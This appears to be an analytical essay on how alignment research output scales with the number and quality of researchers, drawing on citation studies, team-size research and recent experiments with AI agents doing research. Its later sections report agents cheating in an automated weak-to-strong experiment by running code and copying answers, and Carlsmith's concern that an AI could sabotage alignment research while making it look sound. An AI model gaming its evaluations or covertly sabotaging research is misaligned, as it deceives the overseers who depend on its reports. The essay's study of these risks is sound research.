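In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, by contrast, the AI researcher Jason Wei judges a career by its best five works, so a researcher can have dozens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing something seminal every few years. Wei also thinks weaknesses hardly matter, and knows a top AI researcher who probably couldn't pass a basic coding interview. In Wei's view, interviews suit the field poorly because they penalize mistakes and miss rare strengths.

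The essay is about individual careers. Applying the idea to a whole field requires assuming that only the field's best contribution counts. Wei doesn't make this much stronger claim, but it is close to what people mean when they say that alignment needs one deep idea.

Under that assumption, extra people help only by raising the best result. If output is lognormal, the typical best among n people, as a multiple of the median researcher's output, is

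e^(σz), where Φ(z)ⁿ = ½

There is an even chance that all n people fall below the typical best. With σ at 1.28, the typical best of 100 people is about 23 times the median, and the typical best of 1,000 is about 60 times the median.

If part of the work is serial, Amdahl's law limits the gain instead. Suppose a project would take one person 40 years, including four years of steps that must be done in sequence. Ten people would need 4 + 36/10 years, or 7.6. No team could finish in less than four years, whatever its size. The table compares the three cases, with output in multiples of the median researcher's.

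| Number of people | Total output | Typical best person's output | Time to finish the 40-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 7 | 7.6 years |
| 100 | 227 | 23 | 4.4 years |
| 1,000 | 2,269 | 60 | 4.0 years |

Growing from 100 people to 1,000 multiplies the total by ten and the best result by 2.6, but makes the project only 8% faster.

If only the best result counts, the number of researchers matters more when tails are heavier, although people who believe in very heavy tails often conclude that numbers don't matter. Under a power law that obeys the 10/50 rule, having ten times as many researchers raises the typical best result fivefold instead of 2.6-fold, because a newcomer who outdoes everybody tends to do so by a wider margin.

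The number of researchers matters even more if alignment is a problem that somebody either solves or doesn't. Suppose that one researcher in 10,000 could solve it and nobody can tell who. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the field at 604 people, so the chance that it contains such a person is 6%. Adding 1,000 people would raise the chance to 15%, almost in proportion to the growth of the field. This assumes that newcomers are as likely as current researchers to have the ability, which Yudkowsky and Wentworth would deny.

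How efforts combine also determines how much harm newcomers can do before the field would be better off without them. Suppose 1,000 people join the 604 and are typically half as productive. If output adds up, the total rises by 83%, and the field still gains if crowding makes everyone 40% less productive. If only the best result counts, the typical best rises by about 8%, and a loss of 8% in everyone's productivity cancels the gain. The sceptics of 2022 had heard leading researchers complain that newcomers were taking up their time. Someone who thinks only the best work counts may find that complaint decisive, but it can be accepted by someone who thinks output adds up and still wants the field to grow.

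### Searching for the same ideas

Researchers can also add less than expected because they keep finding the same things. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe this with a tree. They work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and they wanted to compare AI agents with human researchers. A person can reach every apple, but a robot can reach only those in the lowest part of the tree, which holds a fraction λ of them. If people put in effort x and robots put in effort y, and they find unpicked apples at rates r and s, the fraction of apples left is

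λe^(−rx − sy) + (1 − λ)e^(−rx)

The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can.

With people alone, the formula reduces to e^(−rx). If 100 researchers would find half of the available ideas in a year, another 100 would find half of the rest, or a quarter of the total, and a third 100 would find an eighth. Epoch AI points out that the value of an extra researcher of the same quality therefore falls exponentially. This result assumes that researchers search independently and that each unit of effort finds ideas at a rate proportional to the number still undiscovered. Epoch AI calls both assumptions debatable, because researchers can coordinate and don't all think alike. Cunningham and Shetty also acknowledge that real people direct their attention instead of searching at random.

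The same formula can describe ordinary and exceptional researchers if the robots stand for the ordinary ones and the apples for ideas. Suppose ordinary researchers can reach the easiest 70% of ideas, and exceptional researchers have time to find half of the ideas at every level of difficulty. If enough ordinary researchers join to find all the easier ideas, the total found rises from 50% to 85%, but half of the harder ideas are still missing. A funder who counts ideas would be very pleased with that increase. Wentworth would reply that the ideas humanity needs are among the hardest, and that the additional researchers haven't found any of those.

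In this version, ordinary researchers don't even save the exceptional ones any time, because the exceptional ones keep searching the whole tree at random. In practice, exceptional researchers would probably stop searching bare branches, and ordinary researchers would then speed up work on the hardest ideas by finishing the easier ones.

Epoch AI gives another example in which extra people add little. A company has enough computing power to run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

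In this example, though, more computing power can replace the superstar. With enough for fifteen experiments, the very good researcher should also get three insights. The superstar is therefore worth about as much as a 50% increase in computing power, which would cost a leading AI company a very large sum. The example applies less well to a safety team studying small models, whose members can each run their own experiments, or to someone thinking about ARC's diamond problem, who needs no experiments.

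### How much AI progress depends on numbers

Terence Coelho asked on an online forum roughly how many technical AI researchers would have to quit to halve the speed of AI progress over the next year. Someone else replied with a rough estimate that, if those who quit were chosen at random, the number of researchers would have to fall about fifteenfold, as if Anthropic went from 1,000 researchers to 66.

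If progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power a, the estimate means that

(1/15)^a = 1/2

so a is about 0.26. On the same curve, ten times as many researchers would make progress 80% faster, and expanding a field from 604 people to 1,604 would make it 28% faster. Growth would probably add less than this, because the calculation assumed that each further loss hurts more as a cut gets deeper.

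The estimate is very uncertain. When its author varied the assumptions, the necessary cut ranged from about 7-fold to 69-fold in the middle 60% of cases. Sometimes no cut was large enough, because growing computing power alone kept progress above half its present speed.

It also concerns work on making AI more capable, where much of the progress comes from computing power. Alignment researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, benefit less from added computing power, so losing most of them might slow alignment more. The exponent could instead be lower if alignment depends more on steps that must be done in sequence.

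Coelho's actual question was about losing the best researchers. If researchers' contributions add up and follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.28, losing the best 59% would do as much damage as losing a random 93%. Others in the discussion thought losing far fewer would be enough. One attributed most of an AI company's success to a few dozen people, and guessed that each company has about 100 who would be very hard to replace, such as an engineer who wrote an entire subsystem that everyone else relies on. But the damage from someone's departure isn't a measure of their talent, because a person can be hard to replace for what they know about a particular system, which another good engineer could have learned.

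Steady progress in other industries can take a lot of labour. By one estimate, keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This suggests that output doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of researchers. It also suggests that a few exceptional engineers would not have been enough, since companies presumably hired all those people because they needed them.

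### Whether science needs its ordinary researchers

In *The Revolt of the Masses*, the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to mediocre people. Sociologists call this the Ortega hypothesis. They call the opposing view, that the best scientists build mainly on the work of other leading scientists, the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

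Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, tested the idea in physics. According to the science blog Nintil, they took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. About 60% of the citations went to physicists at nine leading departments, who made up 21% of the profession. Researchers with more than 60 citations were about 8% of the total but got 43% of the citations. Less important papers also relied disproportionately on eminent scientists. The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists, and considered halving the number of new doctorates.

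Their figures are less striking given what was already known about output. If output is lognormal with σ = 1.17, the value for Polish scientists' publications, the top 8% of people produce 41% of the total. With σ = 1.28, they produce 45%. So an elite of 8% could get 43% of the citations just by writing 43% of the papers, even if those papers were no more useful than anyone else's. People outside this elite received the other 57% of the citations.

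The Coles answered that less distinguished scientists were easier to replace, so somebody else would soon have done the work that a great physicist cited. It would be much harder to replace Murray Gell-Mann, who helped develop the theory of quarks, than someone cited once in one of his papers. They also noted that nearly half of the articles published in the *Physical Review* in 1963 received at most one citation in 1966. If a field has 100 ordinary researchers and its leaders use the work of only 30, it could in theory do without the other 70, but somebody would have to identify those 70 in advance. The Coles believed that university departments could recognise promising applicants, but the evidence on peer review suggests that they would make many mistakes.

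One of the Coles later found evidence against their conclusion. American universities hired more and more assistant professors of physics during the 1960s, and then many fewer. Cole and Meyer reported in 1985 that the proportion who did well-cited work hardly changed. If the extra places had gone to weaker candidates, that proportion should have been smaller in the larger groups. Instead, when universities hired twice as many people, they got about twice as many good physicists. Many of those hired still had little success, and 45% of the 1963–1965 group received no citations in eleven years.

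This is some of the best evidence for expanding a field, because it compares larger and smaller intakes directly instead of relying on citation patterns. However, the comparison covered only work in two leading journals, and physics already had plenty of trained candidates. The evidence suggests that physics wasn't running out of talent in the 1960s, but a field that grew tenfold within a few years still might run out.

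Later citation studies mostly supported the Coles' original paper. The largest by far, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff's *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010), examined about 870,000 papers from 2003 and nearly 10 million of their references, and sorted both by how often they were cited. Highly cited papers cited other highly cited papers more often than less-cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

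Bornmann and colleagues worried that authors might cite papers because they were already famous. They repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone citing them to know how well cited they would become, and got very similar results. They suggested concentrating funding on researchers with a record of high-impact work, at least in the life and health sciences.

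Their test can't establish that the other researchers are unnecessary. Even the most successful papers cited many papers with only medium impact, and Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether those successful papers could have succeeded without them. A biologist may get an idea from a famous paper and the measurement needed to test it from an obscure one. Each is a single entry in the reference list, but the project may have needed both.

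Reference lists are also incomplete. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts argued in the 1980s that scientists leave out much of what influences them. For example, if a paper combines results from ten earlier ones, later authors may cite only the combined paper, so the ten seem to have contributed nothing. According to Nintil, the objection has less force today because researchers cite more thoroughly, and adding the missing citations would probably favour famous papers even more.

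The misprints Simkin traced point to the opposite problem, that authors cite work they haven't read. *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (Hoerman and Nowicke, 1995) reports similar copied errors in papers on the Ortega hypothesis, which themselves used citations to measure influence.

### When a leading scientist dies

If exceptional researchers make the people around them much more productive, their colleagues should do noticeably worse without them. This is hard to test with scientists who retire or change jobs, because they may leave when the work is already going badly. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues therefore studied scientists who died early.

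"Superstar Extinction" (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Their coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. For a star with 50 such coauthors, that loss would equal the output of about three of them. This supports the view that a few people matter to everyone else's work, though most of the coauthors' output evidently didn't depend on the stars.

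A larger study in 2019 followed the research areas of 452 star life scientists who had died early. The stars' collaborators published less in those areas afterwards, but scientists who had never worked with them published about 8% more. Duede and Evans (2024) explain in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that these outsiders tended to use different approaches, that their papers were unusually well cited, and that the areas often developed in new directions.

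The outsiders could apparently have contributed earlier but had stayed away. A star may deter newcomers without meaning to, since they may avoid a subject that a famous researcher and several former students already seem to have covered. The advocates of growth in 2022 made a similar complaint about alignment, where they thought new arrivals had learned to defer to established researchers. The result gives funders a reason to support people outside leading researchers' circles.

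It gives less support to recruiting beginners. The people who moved into a dead scientist's subject were mostly trained scientists with ideas from elsewhere, more like the physicists Wentworth wants than the average fellowship applicant. The subjects were also established areas of biology, with results that outsiders could build on. In alignment, leading researchers disagree about what the problem is, so there might be less for anyone to take over if they left.

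Duede and Evans use an example from the history of AI to show what can happen when many people share an approach. Programs that followed explicit logical rules had quick early success, and for decades work on them drew money and interest away from neural networks. They did well on problems such as chess and theorem proving, but then researchers ran out of problems that suited them. Another thousand people working on such programs would have added far less than a few dozen working on neural networks, although those few dozen would also have had to wait for faster computers. Whether a newcomer adds something therefore depends partly on what everyone else is doing.

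### What happens in very large fields

Researchers in a crowded field may also stop noticing good ideas. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) gives two reasons. Readers who can't keep up with the literature judge new papers by how they relate to famous ones, so authors present their work as an addition to something familiar. So many new ideas also appear at once that none gets enough attention to spread across the whole field. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand onto a pile. One grain can set off an avalanche across the entire pile if the sand falls slowly, but when it falls quickly, many small avalanches interfere with each other.

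They tested this with 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. When a subject publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers changes a lot from one year to the next (a correlation of 0.25). At 100,000 papers a year, the ranking is more stable (a correlation of 0.74). In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

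Successful papers also rose faster in larger subjects. In 1980, a paper that eventually joined the top 0.1% of a small subject typically took nine years to get there, as more people discovered it. In the largest subjects, papers that reached the top 0.1% typically did so within a year. If people need years to recognize a good idea, as they might with a new statement of the alignment problem, a very large field seems to be a bad place for it.

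Chu and Evans also measured how often new papers displaced older work instead of building on it. The table gives the share of papers they found to be among the most disruptive 5% of all papers, and the number of papers this share implies.

| Papers a subject publishes each year | Highly disruptive proportion | Highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

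The table could be quoted in favor of a small field (middle column) or a large one (right-hand column). A hundred times as many papers produce only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, but their number still rises. Growth would do harm overall only if disruptive papers became so much harder to find among the others that fewer of them had any effect than before. Chu and Evans think something like this happens, and their results on rankings support them, though they didn't measure scientific progress itself.

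Fields also tend to grow as they get older, so maturity could explain part of the pattern. Chu and Evans acknowledge in the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they can't rule this out, although field size still made a difference after they controlled for time. Experienced scientists also changed their habits, citing the famous papers more often when their field was publishing more.

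AI safety is still small by these standards. If its 604 researchers averaged three papers a year, they would publish about 1,800, near the bottom of the range. Another 1,000 researchers would bring the total to about 4,800. The field would have to grow more than fivefold to reach 10,000 papers a year, and even then it would be a tenth of the size at which Chu and Evans found the strongest effects. But many safety papers compete for attention with the rest of AI research, which is already one of the largest subjects in the data, so keeping the safety field small wouldn't protect its researchers from that competition.

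### Small teams and large ones

A field can grow without its teams getting bigger, so funders have to decide whether newcomers should join existing projects or start new ones. For several years, the best-known evidence favoured small teams.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed about 43 million scientific articles, along with patents and software. *Nature* published a later version in 2019. They used the disruption index

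D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the article but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index is 1 if every later paper cites the article without its references, and −1 if every later paper cites both. Important work can score low. A 1995 paper on cooling sodium atoms into a new state of matter helped win a Nobel Prize, but other scientists nearly always cited it with its predecessors, because it confirmed by experiment what theorists had already predicted.

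Wu and colleagues found that people working alone were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most-cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. Teams of ten were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper and seldom wrote a highly disruptive one. Small teams do different kinds of research, which explains part of the effect, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for their subject.

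These results appeared to support the advocates of many small groups, but even then AI safety funders had two reasons to be careful. The pattern was missing in engineering and computing, perhaps because researchers there publish mainly at conferences and the data included only journals. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were also no more disruptive than large ones, so funders didn't seem to get more disruptive work by choosing small teams.

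Petersen and colleagues then questioned the index. They controlled for the number of references and citations, counted citations over five years, and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, got the same result with similar methods, but found that smaller teams were again more disruptive when they counted citations over ten years or more. They argued that small teams' work takes longer to attract attention, so a short limit hides its influence.

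*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) identifies a more serious problem. Larger teams cite more references, and a long reference list automatically lowers the index. Suppose each later author who cites a paper has a 5% chance of also citing any particular one of its references. If the paper has five references, 23% of these authors will cite at least one, but if it has fifty, 92% will, and the paper will look much less disruptive with the same ideas.

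Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Larger teams then had higher disruption scores, whether citations were counted over two years, thirty years or without any limit, so using a longer period doesn't restore the original finding. Differences in the length of reference lists may also affect Chu and Evans's figures on disruption, if papers in large subjects have longer lists, but not their figures on which papers stay at the top.

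To avoid the problem, Huang and Xie proposed comparing a paper with each of its references separately and averaging the results. Across 47 million papers, the average score on this measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They checked the measure against six collections of outstanding work, including papers that won the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. In each collection, a celebrated paper had at least a 94% chance of scoring higher than an ordinary one. With the older index, the chance ranged from 26% to 79%.

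That test may make the new measure look better than it is, because a paper's score also rises as it gains citations. Suppose a paper cites a reference that has 100 citations, and 5% of the work citing the paper also cites the reference. The paper scores 0.86 against the reference if it has 1,000 citations, but only 0.15 if it has 20. Prizewinning papers are heavily cited, so they would score well even if the measure barely captured whether they had displaced earlier ideas. Large teams' papers also tend to get more citations, which could raise their scores in the same way.

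Huang and Xie also report that Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same decades. The average can be misleading, because a single paper with 1,000 authors among the 468 papers they used to test the measure would raise the average by about two.

Their work removes the main statistical reason for believing that small teams have an advantage. Anyone who wants many small groups in AI safety now has to rely on the other arguments, such as the need to try different approaches and the difficulty of managing large organisations. They don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive. Larger teams may have more money, better equipment or different subjects.

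A team's members may matter more than its size. Zheng and Hou (2025) studied 14 million papers in 19 disciplines in *Synergy, not size* and found that papers with certain exceptional authors scored more than six times as high on a version of the disruption index. Authors with a record of disruptive work raised a team's score, while highly cited authors lowered it. If this holds in AI safety, a funder who picked people by citations would often pick the wrong ones.

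The finding about exceptional authors suggests that researchers' quality matters more than their number, but it shares the older index's weaknesses and may arise because able people join promising projects. Zheng and Hou's claim that "synergy" explains most of the effect of team size is even weaker. They calculated a team's synergy from its size and discipline, using how common teams of each size were, so two teams of five in the same discipline always have the same synergy, however well their members work together.

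## How AI that does research changes the balance

AI models can now write the code for an experiment, run it and report the result, which is much of the work that Jones wanted great engineers to do. If AI makes that work plentiful, research may be limited mainly by human judgement about what to try and what to believe. But AI may make good judgement plentiful too, and then a funder would have less reason to look for either ten outstanding people or a thousand competent ones.

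### Who gains from AI assistance

The employers and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected judgement to become scarcer. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" within three years, and teams were starting to let AI agents build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents than junior engineers. Seniors noticed the AI's bad designs and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste who could direct AI systems.

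Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 80 of them spent on code. If an agent writes the code and a senior engineer needs 10 hours to check and correct it, the project takes 30 hours. If a junior engineer needs 50 hours for the same work, it takes 70. Even if the two were equally fast before, the senior is now more than twice as fast.

Trials with earlier tools found a different pattern. Microsoft, Accenture and a third company gave randomly chosen programmers an assistant that suggests the next lines of code. They completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI. These trials predate the agents of late 2026, so they don't refute MATS's interviewees. They suggest that experience helps most when the AI does a whole job and somebody has to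 judge the result.

Shockley's eight hurdles are another reason AI might narrow the gaps between researchers. If skill varies equally and independently across the eight steps, and AI does five of them equally well for everyone, the σ of 1.17 for Polish scientists falls to 0.72 and the top 1%'s share of output falls from 12% to 5%. The gaps would stay wide if people differ most in the remaining steps, such as choosing the problem, or in how well they check the AI's work.

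### Testing research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research taste: skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Its eight open-ended problems in AI research covered subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The person or model taking the test could only describe experiments. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results, so programming skill mattered little. Each run had 40 hours of computing time.

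Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared models with the best human attempt at each problem. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

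Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Its final results were only about 14% better, so its main advantage was reaching a similar result sooner.

The experts all had the same problem, equipment and programmer, so their results could have shown how much people differ in taste. Jaffe and Sherburn report "a large variance in human performance" and plot it, but don't state its size. Each expert also made only one attempt, so a good result could come from taste or luck. Sinatra and colleagues could separate the two for physicists because each physicist had written many papers.

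How impressive Opus 5.5's result is depends on how much experts vary in efficiency, because it was compared with the best of about three people. If experts' efficiency is lognormal with σ = 0.5, the best of three is typically about 1.5 times as efficient as the median expert, and Opus 5.5 is about 3.5 times as efficient as the median. With σ = 1, Opus 5.5 is more than five times as efficient as the median.

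The experts with the strongest runs were better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. They first repeated the same training to measure how much the score varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated experiments this way. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the final submissions they classified, from either the models or the experts.

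The models also had a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried this harder version, and they might have slowed down too. Nobody in the study had to decide which problem was worth solving.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to that decision. They had Claude write proposals for empirical safety research and asked experienced safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then used the judgements the researchers were most confident about to make a test of 92 pairs of proposals, each with a clear favourite. Other researchers scored the favourite higher 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60%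 of the time, and almost all the models were hard to distinguish from random guessing.

The researchers weren't much better before they talked to each other, when they agreed only 53% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve and those of two researchers have a correlation of ρ, they will agree about a pair with a probability of

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

Agreement of 53% implies a ρ of about 0.09. If the researchers' mistakes were independent, each researcher's scores would correlate at √0.09, or about 0.3, with the proposals' true merit. That is within the range that seemed reasonable for NIH reviewers. The proposals in a set answered the same question and came from the same model, so they may have differed less in merit than real applications do. The test also measures agreement with people, who may all be wrong about which proposal would work.

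### Many attempts in place of taste

An AI system may not need good taste if it can try many ideas, including bad ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) bases this argument on an experiment on training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Two researchers spent seven days on existing methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of the gap in five days, for about $18,000.

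The researchers still had to keep the agents from all trying the same thing, so they gave each a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the two people.

Some of the agents also cheated. In a task where the strong model had to predict whether code was correct, one agent ran the code and copied the answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they hadn't predicted any of the agents' tricks. They disqualified the entries that cheated, and found that understanding and verifying the legitimate solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. But when they tried one of the best methods on a production version of Claude, the improvement was too small to distinguish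 from noise.

*Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026) described proposing research directions as the only meaningful role people had in this work. A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), suggests that agents may not need people even for that. In the study, agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them.

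For all seven faults the researchers tackled, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

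People still decided which faults to study and how to measure them. Those decisions mattered because when agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Anthropic also points out that the tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

Mathematics offers a much larger example of breadth. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October 2026, presents an unreleased model's new results on open problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model tackled about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Most results took, on average, as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking.

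That is about one family of results for every eleven problems. Few people may have tried some of these open problems, but solving hundreds of them used to require hundreds of pieces of skilled human work. Nobody had to predict which problems could be solved, because trying all of them took little effort.

Mathematics may be a poor guide to alignment because a proof can be checked step by step, while no program can check the claim that a training method will still work on a system far more capable than its supervisors. OpenAI, for example, released some of its proofs in a form that the computer program Lean can check.

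Suppose an AI system proposes answers to 4,000 alignment questions and 372 are right. A human reviewer who accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones would keep about 298 right answers and 726 wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers would be right. If only 40 of the 4,000 answers were right, the figure for the same reviewer would be 4%, because there would be fewer right answers to find among the wrong ones.

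### Which alignment research is easiest to automate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that alignment research will be easier to automate where people can evaluate the results. In some of this research, a number measures progress, like the gap that Wen and colleagues' agents closed. More of it resembles ordinary science, where people have to interpret an experiment but can test their interpretation with another one. In conceptual research, people can only evaluate an idea by thinking and arguing about it, and Carlsmith thinks the long disagreements in philosophy show how unreliable that is.

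Evaluation matters because developers improve an AI system by rewarding good work. If they can't recognise it, they may reward whatever sounds convincing or agrees with what they already believe. ARC's diamond problem is the same, except that the developers there judge a camera image instead of a research paper.

The results of *TasteVal* and *TASTE* fit this argument. Models beat the experts when they had a score to improve, but did much worse than people at judging which proposals were good, though the two tests differ in other ways too. Carlsmith notes that AI could have an advantage in conceptual work because it doesn't have to wait for experiments, and he already finds current models helpful for thinking through conceptual questions.

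Carlsmith also thinks that automated empirical research could help with conceptual research. Many AIs could test ways of checking work that people find hard to judge, such as breaking a judgement into smaller ones or having AI systems debate. They could also study whether a model that works honestly on problems people can easily check does the same on harder-to-check ones, and look for signs of dishonesty inside the model. The aim is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, which Carlsmith thinks is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that building it won't require major conceptual advances.

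Wentworth's Carol also counted on AI systems to solve the hard part, but Carlsmith doesn't assume they will. An AI with aims of its own might sabotage the research while making it look sound. There may be too few alignment experts to provide the examples and feedback that training needs, or too little time to use the AI researchers once they exist. If people can't trust the AI, they have to rely on checking its output, which again works best for empirical research.

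### How many people each position now calls for

People who think alignment needs a few exceptional researchers should now expect even less from recruiting a thousand ordinary ones. If good human helpers let a visionary work twice as fast, agents might do the same without anyone hiring or managing a team. Yudkowsky and Wentworth should also expect agents to make progress mainly on easy problems, because those have measurable scores to improve. The few people who can recognise real progress would then have far more to read. If AI systems also learn to recognise it, the argument for finding those people disappears.

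The case for a much larger field is somewhat weaker now, because it relied on work that can be split among many people, and agents do that kind of work most cheaply. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees. A million dollars buys about 6,700 hours of a researcher's time or 250,000 hours of an agent's, not counting the cost of computing for the experiments. A larger field would probably need fewer people to run experiments and more to choose what to measure, build tests that agents can't cheat on, and check whether results hold up elsewhere. Jones's engineers could do much of this work.

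If the number of research leads limits progress, agents should let each lead run several times as many projects, so a shortage of leads would hold back more work. Agents could also make the shortage last longer. In the example of a field growing at 20% a year, growth falls to 10% if every lead replaces two of their four contributors with agents. If they replace all four, the field stops producing leads. Each lead may still get more done this way, so funders might have to pay for junior places as training, even when an agent could do the work for less.

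All three positions imply that people must check AI output, but how many people depends on whether the work can be scored reliably. Chen and colleagues' agents produced roughly 150 methods for each of ten faults. Someone who trusts the scores could read the five highest-scoring methods for each fault, or 50 in total. Without scores, people would have to examine all 1,500.

Several ordinary checkers can also do the work of one very good one. In the example with 4,000 answers, a second reviewer with the same accuracy, checking only the answers the first accepted, would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 29% to 62%. A third would raise it to 87%. The three reviewers would make about 5,400 checks in total, enough to keep about 25 people busy for a year if each check took a day. They would also reject nearly half of the right answers.

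This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If the same flawed argument convinces all three, the second and third add nothing, and more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't help. Yudkowsky expects most of the field to share its blind spots. If he is right, a funder should look for the one person who notices the flaw. If reviewers' mistakes are mostly independent, the funder can instead hire competent people and have them check the same work separately.
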